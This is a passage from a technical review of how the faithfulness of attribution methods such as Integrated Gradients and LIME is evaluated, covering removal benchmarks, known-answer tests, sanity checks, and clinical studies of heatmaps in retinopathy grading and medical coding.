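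Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0. Of the four versions of Integrated Gradients tested, one was the worst in the first ranking and the best in the second. When they replaced the removed pixels with averages of their neighbours instead, the correlation rose to about 0.6.

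Retraining also became unnecessary, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. The time to evaluate one method fell from 3,903 seconds to 33. A test whose result depends entirely on the order of removal can't be trusted, though agreement between the two orders doesn't prove that either ranking is right.

ROAD is still used for images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to check that a new variant of Integrated Gradients doesn't owe its good removal scores to information leaking through the masks. The variant has the best combined score on all three image classifiers.

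*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that ROAD is still sensitive to the shape of the mask. Blurring an attribution map, or replacing each value with the largest one nearby, improved the ROAD score in most comparisons. Neither operation uses the model, so neither can add information about it. This is a good reason for caution, but the improved scores aren't necessarily wrong, because blurring can also remove noise from a map, and a less noisy map may better show which regions matter.

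ROAD is hard to apply to medical records because diagnosis codes have no neighbouring values, and a missing code can't be replaced with an average of, say, pneumonia and diabetes. Laboratory values do have neighbours in time, and one of the clinical benchmarks uses a similar principle when it replaces a removed value with the nearest reading.

### Training on incomplete inputs

A more direct remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. For every example in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy with the same label but most of its words removed at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average. On incomplete texts, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

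It also changed the faithfulness scores. These are the comprehensiveness scores, in percentage points, for LIME and Integrated Gradients on five text datasets:

| Dataset | LIME, standard model | Integrated Gradients, standard model | LIME, specially trained model | Integrated Gradients, specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.3 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 16.8 | 36.3 | 12.2 |
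| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 26.5 | 34.0 | 20.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 15.5 | 28.6 | 11.8 |

With the special training, LIME's lead shrinks by a third to a half on most datasets, but LIME stays ahead on all five. It also leads on sufficiency throughout. So the off-distribution problem may have exaggerated the difference between the two methods without changing which came first.

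LIME leads here but trailed in the clinical benchmarks. One likely reason is that Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the network per text, while Fan and colleagues gave LIME only 200 variants for much longer inputs.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, leave the original model alone and fine-tune a copy on inputs with random gaps. They then limit the test to gaps of the size that the copy has seen. Let d be the number of entries, β the largest share removed in fine-tuning, s the number of top-ranked entries under test and α the share of these that the evaluator would like to remove. The evaluator removes

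min(α · s, β · d)

entries, chosen at random from the top s. With 100 entries and β = 0.1, a test of the top 50 removes ten of them at most, however large α is.

One way to test the scores is to add more and more noise to a plausible attribution. A good score should rank the resulting versions from least to most noisy. In a test on boiler sensor readings with attributions from Integrated Gradients, the scores were computed by keeping only the top-ranked entries. The correlation between each score's ranking and the correct one was 0.22 for ordinary removal, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. When the top entries were removed instead, all three correlations were nearly perfect. On a second sensor dataset and on film reviews, ordinary removal already recovered the overall order perfectly.

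The worst failure was on CIFAR-100 images, where the removal test ranked the noisiest versions of one attribution method best. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the reverse, ordinary removal scored −0.81, ROAR −0.99 and F-Fidelity 0.60. Removal scores can therefore be badly misleading, though they often aren't. Nobody has run this check on diagnosis codes.

The check tests only whether a score can detect noise in one method's attributions, which is easier than deciding which of two methods is more faithful when they make different systematic mistakes. Another limitation is that F-Fidelity evaluates the fine-tuned copy, which may use different features from the original model.

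Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid needing a separate copy of the model by training the one people will use to handle masked words. They leave half of each training batch complete. In the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text and mask that share of its words at random. After training, a statistical test compares the network's internal activity on the test inputs with its activity on randomly masked validation texts, and flags inputs that look unfamiliar. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that an input is familiar, but the earlier evaluations didn't check for familiarity at all.

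They then mask the top-ranked words in steps, recomputing the attributions each time as in recursive ROAR but without retraining. On 16 text datasets, methods that mask words to compute their attributions were generally more faithful than gradient-based methods, which include Integrated Gradients. This may be because the training prepares the model for masked words but not for the points between a mask and a word, where Integrated Gradients computes gradients. Since the approach depends on this training, a hospital could use it for its next mortality model but not to check the one it already has.

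### Making training part of the definition

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this requirement into the definition of faithfulness. They call an attribution faithful, for a given family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within ξ.
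- **Validity:** training covered the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

Agreement is stricter than comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which use only the order of the features. For example, Integrated Gradients gives each of the two findings in min(1, x₁ + x₂) a score of 0.5. Removing either finding alone does not change the output, so these scores fail agreement for any tolerance below 0.5.

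Requiring altered inputs to resemble the training data would disqualify many published removal scores, high or low. For example, replacing a creatinine value with zero is invalid if no patient in the training data had a value of zero. Removing two codes from a list of 40 would probably be valid, because the model was trained on many shorter lists.

The definition suits Steerling-8B, the language model that the same paper presents, because its training masks words throughout. But Hase and colleagues' argument points to a drawback. A deployed model will sometimes receive patient records unlike its training data, and its output for those records still affects patients. Someone investigating such a case wants to know which entries drove the output, and under this definition no removal test could give a valid answer.

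### When the reference matches the replacement

Even with perfectly familiar inputs, a removal test can favour a method whose reference input equals the replacement value. Take a linear model in which the logit rises by 0.02 per mmol/L of sodium and by 0.5 per mmol/L of lactate. A patient has a sodium of 140 and a lactate of 4.0, and the medians are 139 and 1.5. Integrated Gradients ranks sodium first with a reference of zero, and lactate first with the medians as the reference. Removing only the top-ranked value lowers the logit as follows:

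| Reference input | Top-ranked value | Fall when zero replaces it | Fall when the median replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Sodium | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Median | Lactate | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Each reference gives the higher score when the test replaces removed features with that reference's values. Both attributions are exactly right, because they measure different things about the same model. It is reasonable to test an attribution on what it measures, but a comparison is unfair if the test fits only one of the methods.

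This effect may appear in the clinical benchmarks, where Integrated Gradients did relatively better whenever the replacement matched its reference. To measure it, researchers would have to vary both the reference and the replacement, for instance by scoring three references under each of three replacements. None of the three benchmarks reports such a test. Sturmfels and colleagues compared several references on photographs with removal tests that blurred the image, but Hase and colleagues describe that work as a case study, not a full comparison.

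Other studies handle the problem differently. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses the mask token as the reference for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, as the replacement inside LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, and as the removal value in the test. This treats those five methods equally, but it can't do the same for raw attention, which has no reference. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages its results over three kinds of removal so that no single choice decides the outcome.

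Hase and colleagues' comparison was less even. LIME hid words by blocking attention to them, as the special training did, while Integrated Gradients started from mask tokens. Some of LIME's lead may come from this match with the training. Integrated Gradients had no such advantage in Madsen and colleagues' retraining study of the MIMIC texts either, because it used a zero reference while the test used mask tokens.

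### Comparing one model with another

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend on how a model spreads its reliance over the features. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four yes-or-no features:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With all four features present, both models output 1. Each feature's exact attribution is its weight, so no method can give more accurate attributions. Removing f₁'s features one at a time, from most to least important, produces cumulative drops in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For f₂, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90.

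Sufficiency is computed by removing the least important features first. The average fall is then 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂, and lower is better. Perfect attributions therefore score 0.75 and 0.50 on f₁, and 0.90 and 0.35 on f₂. The attributions for f₂ look more faithful only because f₂ relies mostly on x₃.

The remedy is to divide by what is possible. For each model and input, Edin and colleagues look for the orders of removal with the highest and lowest AOPC, and rescale:

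normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Perfect attributions now get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 on both models.

Finding the two limits takes a lot of computation. An exact search tries every order of the features, and 12 features can be ordered in 479 million ways. Edin and colleagues also offer an approximate search that builds the order one feature at a time and keeps only the best few candidates. The number of model runs it needs grows with the square of the number of features. With five candidates, one patient's record with 1,000 entries would need about five million runs. Edin and colleagues needed 1,000 candidates for their dataset of news articles.

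The highest possible score varies a lot between real models. On one dataset, it averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

They found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare AOPC across models, and the possibility that each model has different score limits casts doubt on those comparisons. In one of the eleven, by Hase and colleagues, the lower comprehensiveness of the specially trained models may partly reflect a lower maximum possible score, and not just more familiar inputs. More recently, Bhusal and colleagues trained image classifiers in three different ways and used ROAD scores to argue that their preferred training doesn't sacrifice faithfulness. That conclusion isn't secure without the limits for each classifier.

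Rescaling affects rankings of methods within one model much less. On a single input, every method's score has the same two limits, so rescaling can't change the methods' order. It can still change the order of their averages, because it gives more weight to patients whose scores can vary only a little. Suppose one method leads another by 0.05 on a patient whose scores can span 0.1, and trails by 0.10 on a patient whose scores can span 0.8. It loses on the raw average. After rescaling, it leads by 0.5 on the first patient and trails by 0.125 on the second, so it wins on the average.

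It is fairly safe to say that Integrated Gradients scored higher than LIME on the same StageNet model, but StageNet's higher scores don't establish that it is more explainable than a Transformer.

### Telling real attributions from random ones

The best evidence in favour of the two scores comes from Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They define a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two attributions. Since nobody knows the true ranking, they pair a real attribution with random numbers and assume that the real one is more faithful. The real ones come from LIME, occlusion, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They tested six scores on 8,000 such pairs for each of three text datasets and two networks:

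| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the decision flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word flips the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

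Monotonicity and correlation both compare attribution sizes with the changes in probability when words are added or removed. The last score is so low because removing one word rarely flips a decision, so most pairs tie, and ties count as failures.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do best, but their lead over monotonicity is tiny, and the main reason to prefer them is that they are faster to compute. Even these two scores rate random numbers above a real method's attributions about one time in four. Some of those ratings may be correct, because a real method can do worse than chance on a particular text, but the test counts them all as mistakes.

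Beating random numbers is also an easy test. In the earlier example with five codes, a ranking that missed the most important code still beat the random average. A clinician choosing between Integrated Gradients and Chefer needs a score that can separate two reasonable rankings, and diagnosticity doesn't measure whether a score can do that. The scores also contradict each other on a film review that Chan and colleagues give as an example. Of four methods, sufficiency ranks occlusion first and LIME last, while the share of words removed before the decision flips ranks LIME first and occlusion last.

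A method can pick out influential features but be wrong about whether they raise or lower the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues tested for this by removing the feature with the largest absolute attribution. The method fails on an input if that attribution is positive but the model becomes more confident without the feature. The researchers found that existing scores, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, don't detect such failures. Most of the nine methods they tested were prone to them. Raw attention was the worst, which makes sense because its weights are never negative. In a clinical setting, a method that failed this way would present an entry that lowered a patient's predicted risk as a reason for concern.

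With an error rate of one in four, these scores can't be used to approve an explanation for an individual patient. The error rate matters much less in a benchmark, where random errors largely cancel over 1,000 patients. But averaging can't remove an error that shifts most patients' scores in the same direction, which can happen when the replacement value matches one method's reference.

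## Tests with known answers and expert judgement

Much of the trouble with removal scores comes from having to replace the removed feature with something else. Some researchers avoid this by comparing attributions with a model's known coefficients, with a signal planted in artificial data, or with the effect of changing a network's internal activity. Others compare attributions with evidence that experts have marked, or measure whether heatmaps improve experts' decisions.

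### Coefficients as the right answer

In a logistic regression, anyone can read off how the model weighs each feature. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, treat these coefficients as the correct attribution and measure how closely each method's ranking matches them. Two of their datasets are medical: the Pima Indians diabetes data, with 768 people and eight features, and the Framingham Heart Study, with 3,658 people and 15 features. The table gives the rank correlation with the coefficients, where 1 is a perfect match:

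| Method | Diabetes | Framingham |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients, as run | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Input times gradient | −0.047 | 0.280 |
| SHAP | −0.047 | 0.208 |
| Random ranking | −0.076 | −0.013 |

Integrated Gradients got its perfect score because of a software setting. Agarwal and colleagues ran the method without its last step, the multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so it returned only the average gradient along the path. In a logistic model, the gradient at any point is the coefficients multiplied by a single number. The average gradient therefore ranks the features exactly as the coefficients do, for any data.

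On a logistic model, Integrated Gradients gives feature i a score proportional to wᵢxᵢ when it multiplies by the input and uses a zero reference. Input times gradient does the same, so the two methods rank the features identically. Integrated Gradients as Sundararajan and colleagues defined it would have scored −0.047 and 0.280, which is no better than chance on the diabetes data.

A test that uses a model's coefficients as the answer key can mark Integrated Gradients wrong even when the method is working correctly. Suppose a model's logit rises by 2 per unit of glucose and by 1 per unit of age, with both features scaled to run from 0 to 1. A patient has a glucose of 0.3 and an age of 0.9. Glucose has the larger coefficient, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero ranks age first, because age adds 0.9 to this patient's logit and glucose adds only 0.6. The coefficients are useful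 to a developer who wants to know how strongly the model responds to glucose. A doctor who wants to know why this patient got a high score needs each coefficient multiplied by the patient's value for that feature.

Integrated Gradients would score better than the coefficients on a removal test that uses zeros, since removing age lowers the logit by 0.9 and removing glucose lowers it by 0.6. A second test, from Agarwal and colleagues, adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features and measures how far the prediction moves. Noise of 0.1 shifts the logit by 0.2 through glucose and by 0.1 through age, so the coefficients score better on this test. It measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the patient's values, which is what a gradient describes.

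The same distinction probably explains LIME's near-perfect score, even though it scored worse than Integrated Gradients on all nine of Fan and colleagues' model-task pairs. OpenXAI's version of LIME samples close to the patient, so it estimates the local slope. Its 1,000 samples are also plentiful for only eight or 15 features.

OpenXAI compares attributions with the model's own coefficients, which avoids a flaw in many known-answer tests. If an experimenter builds data in which the outcome depends on features A and B, a model may still learn to use C and D because they are correlated with A and B. A faithful attribution would then point to C and D, but it would count as wrong under a test based on how the data was generated. Comparing attributions with coefficients tests the attribution rather than what the model learned. However, this only works for models simple enough not to need an attribution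 method, so the benchmark uses the noise test for neural networks.

### Signals planted in time series

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which the features and time steps that determine the class are known. Each example has random values for 50 features at 50 time steps. The researchers added 1 to the values in a chosen block of features and time steps for one class, and subtracted 1 for the other. They varied the block's size, shape and position, and generated the background in seven ways, which gave 70 datasets. They then trained recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks, and reported results only for models with over 95% accuracy.

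The attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, usually found the right time steps. Within those steps, they marked nearly every feature as important, including those that contained only noise. In intensive care, such a method would find the hour when a patient deteriorated but highlight nearly every reading from that hour, relevant or not. No method stood out, and many did about as well as a random ranking. Results depended more on the network than on the attribution method.

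These experiments also included a removal test, and a fairer one than most. Because the researchers knew how they had generated the data, they could replace removed values with fresh draws from the same process, so the altered series weren't off-distribution. Even so, the removal test often preferred the wrong method. These are the results for a convolutional network on one of the layouts:

| Method | Area under the accuracy curve (lower means a faster fall) | Match with the planted block (higher is better) |
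|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 64.0 | 0.294 |
| Plain gradient | 64.9 | 0.331 |
| Deep SHAP | 68.3 | 0.344 |

The methods rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Ismail and colleagues report that this was common, with the steepest falls in accuracy mostly coming from the methods with the lowest precision and recall. A method can cause a steep fall by finding a few points that the model's accuracy depends on, even if it misses most of the block and marks noise as important.

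But the planted block isn't a perfect reference either. In some layouts it covers more than a third of the input, and a model can reach 95% accuracy using only a fraction of the block. A faithful attribution would then miss much of the block and have low recall. Low precision is more likely to reflect a fault in the attribution, because features that contain only independent noise are of little use to an accurate model.

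Later work with the same benchmark suggests that part of the problem lies in the networks. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) changed how the models were trained but not the attribution methods. The scores generally improved, so they depend on the model as well as the method. Integrated Gradients was among the best methods for convolutional networks, while Transformers had the worst scores of the architectures tested.

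Ismail and colleagues' remedy was TSR, which scores time steps and features separately and multiplies the results. Applied to plain gradients, it raised the match with the planted block from 0.331 to 0.399 on the layout above and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. In Yeo and colleagues' removal benchmark on real intensive-care data, TSR did much better than Integrated Gradients on only one of five models. Either this confusion is less severe with real records, or the removal scores detect it poorly.

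### Scrambling the network

An attribution that describes a trained network should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output towards the input. At each stage they compared the new attribution map with the original.

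Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, hardly changed even when the whole network was random, so it can't be explaining what the network learned. The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the maps are compared. A bird was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomised, and rankings by absolute attribution stayed similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

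The multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ explains both results. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9, a black reference and a linear model:

| | Weights | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.5, −0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.06, 0.36 |
| Random | −0.3, 0.7, 0.9, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.09, −0.45 |

By size, the two rankings are identical. The black pixels get 0 under any weights, and the brightest pixel tends to come first because it is farthest from the reference. Only the signs show that the model has changed. (Adebayo and colleagues give a formula for the linear case with a stray factor of ½, which doesn't affect the argument.)

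This matters for patient records because many users sort entries by absolute attribution. A creatinine far above the reference value tends to rank high in almost any network, trained or not. The high rank is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on creatinine, though a doctor may find it convincing because doctors look for extreme values.

Two papers from 2021 disputed how much the check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* showed that the results depend on the images. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that methods that leave the backpropagated gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. For Integrated Gradients, the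 rank correlation was near zero once the last layer was random.

The check tests the attribution method alone, and only for one kind of gross failure. Passing it doesn't predict a good removal score. A method that returned new random numbers each time would pass perfectly but do badly in any removal benchmark. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, passed in 2018 but came last on one of the Vision Transformers in Schinagl and colleagues' deletion test. The change of architecture may have lowered its score, since its designers built it for convolutional networks.

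### Changing activity inside a model

The most recent test intervenes on a network's internal features instead of its inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, worked with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that splits the activity in one of its layers into 32,768 features. The experiment had four steps:

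1. Train a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the autoencoder's features. The nonlinear probe used 116 of them.
2. Compute each feature's attribution for the probe's output, with the average activity over 100 training texts as the reference, and average it over many reviews.
3. Increase each feature in turn inside GPT-2, at the last word of the text, and record how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.
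4. Compare the attributions with these measured effects across the 116 features.

With the nonlinear probe, the size of a feature's Integrated Gradients attribution had a modest rank correlation of 0.278 with the size of its effect, which was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP's correlation was nearly the same, at 0.279. For the direction of the effect, Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.046, indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers changed the features at every word instead of only the last, the correlation for size fell to 0.152 and was no longer significant.

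Removal scores can miss errors of direction, as Liu and colleagues found, so it is useful to test direction separately. But this result is weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients than it looks, because of the averaging in step 2. For a linear probe, where Integrated Gradients and SHAP give identical answers, the averaged attribution of feature j is

wⱼ × (mean activity in the evaluated reviews − mean activity in the reference reviews)

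Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between their means is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. Multiplying a weight by this difference destroys the information about direction. The results fit this explanation. The linear probe's plain weights correlated at 0.410 with the direction of the effects, while the averaged attributions correlated at −0.054. The nonlinear probe has no such simple formula, but its attributions were averaged in the same way.

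Attributions for single reviews should correlate with direction better than averaged attributions do. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this with SHAP by switching features off. Among the features active in a given review, the correlation averaged 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the nonlinear one. Both are higher than the correlations for averaged attributions, but still low.

Correlations can also be low because the attributions explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2. A probe can detect sentiment from a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to choose the next word. Even a perfect attribution of the probe would then predict an effect that doesn't occur in GPT-2. The study therefore tests whether a probe and an attribution method together are a good guide to a larger model, and can't show which of the two causes a low correlation.

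To test whether their set-up could detect anything, the researchers made small edits with known effects, using 100 sentence pairs for each kind of edit. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, the linear probe's attributions scored 0.792 at identifying the features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the score was 0.509, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of these pairs. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

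The study also weakens the common argument that an attribution can be trusted because other methods give similar results. With the nonlinear probe, Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.617 with SHAP and 0.804 with a version of input times gradient that used the same reference. All three methods matched one another far better than they matched the measured effects.

### Doctors reading heatmaps

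An attribution could be faithful and still be of no use to a doctor. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested usefulness directly. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the eye. They worked without help, with a deep-learning model's predicted grades, or with the grades and an Integrated Gradients heatmap. For moderate or worse disease, the averages were:

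| Condition | Sensitivity (diseased eyes caught) | Specificity (other eyes cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades only | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Nearly all the gain in sensitivity came from the grades. The heatmap added 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error, and Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases it gave no benefit beyond the grades. If 100 of 1,000 screened patients had moderate or worse disease, the measured differences, taken at face value, imply that adding heatmaps to the grades would catch about one more of them and cause about five more false alarms.

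The study also measured how often readers chose the exact grade out of five. Compared with no assistance, showing readers grades with heatmaps raised accuracy for patients who had retinopathy and lowered it for patients who didn't (P = 0.006). This is probably because heatmaps highlight something even in photographs of healthy eyes, and doctors look for lesions in the bright patches. Assistance made readers more confident overall, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether a heatmap is helping. Assistance also made them slower, though they sped up with practice, most of all with heatmaps.

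The results are more favourable in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an alternative abstract of the study that reports nine readers and 1,804 photographs. For patients with disease, readers chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time unassisted, 56.9% with the model's grades and 61.5% with heatmaps as well, each with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The heatmaps helped most when the model was unsure, when the photograph was poor, or when the disease was advanced and had signs that readers often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. Showing heatmaps only in such cases might avoid some of the harm to healthy patients.

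Other accounts of the study are more favourable than its results. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presents explanations as a way to increase both accuracy and confidence. A review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, says heatmaps led to better grading than "the model predictions alone". Sayres and colleagues found that assisted retina specialists outperformed the model alone, but this is different from comparing doctors given heatmaps with doctors given grades.

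This experiment measures how well the doctor, the model and the heatmap perform together. It didn't include an uninformative heatmap for comparison, such as one from a network with random weights. Such heatmaps can still show the structure of the image, so they might have helped doctors just as much, and we can't tell whether faithfulness contributed anything. If the model wrongly predicts disease, a faithful heatmap may even do harm by directing the doctor to the areas behind that prediction, and a removal test would still give it a high score.

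More recent work again compares models with human criteria. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) use Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM to examine whether retinopathy classifiers follow the same grading scale as eye specialists. Because this design tests the classifiers, it has to assume that the attributions are right. If a heatmap misses a lesion that a specialist would use, either the classifier ignored the lesion or the attribution failed to show that the classifier used it.

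### Evidence marked by medical coders

In medical coding, a model reads a patient's notes and assigns billing codes, and human coders mark the words that justify each code. Researchers can then check whether the attributions for a code fall on those words. The coders mark their evidence without seeing the attributions, so this test is stricter than that of Du and colleagues, who searched the literature for support after seeing BERT-LER's list of risk factors.

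In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024) sought good explanations without paying coders to mark evidence for training. They trained the coding model to be robust to small disturbances of its input, which made its attributions agree better with the coders. They also introduced AttInGrad, an attribution method that combines attention with input times gradient, and report that it beats earlier methods. With both changes, the model's explanations were as good as or better than those of a model trained on marked evidence.

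The gain from robust training shows that this comparison, like the one with planted signals, measures the model as well as the attribution. A fragile model may respond to stray words, and a faithful attribution will highlight them, which lowers its agreement with the coder. Robust training removes some of these responses, so agreement improves even if the attribution method was already accurate.

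*The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) qualifies the claim that marked evidence is unnecessary. The unsupervised approach did about as well as the supervised one overall, but it still used marked evidence to set the attribution threshold for highlighting a word. The supervised approach produced more exact matches and fewer explanations that were empty or missed the evidence altogether. The paper recommends it where exact matches matter.

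It also points out that there is no ground truth for judging false positives. A coder who has found "type 2 diabetes" in the notes doesn't need to mark "metformin" three paragraphs later. If the model relies on the drug name, an attribution that highlights "metformin" is faithful and would score well on a removal test, but it counts as an error when compared with the coder's marks.

Predictions of death in hospital lack even this imperfect answer key, because nobody can mark the entries that justify a 0.30 risk of dying the way a coder can point to the sentence that justifies a diabetes code. The nearest substitute is a severity score such as SOFA, but none of the methods in Yeo and colleagues' benchmark agreed closely with it.
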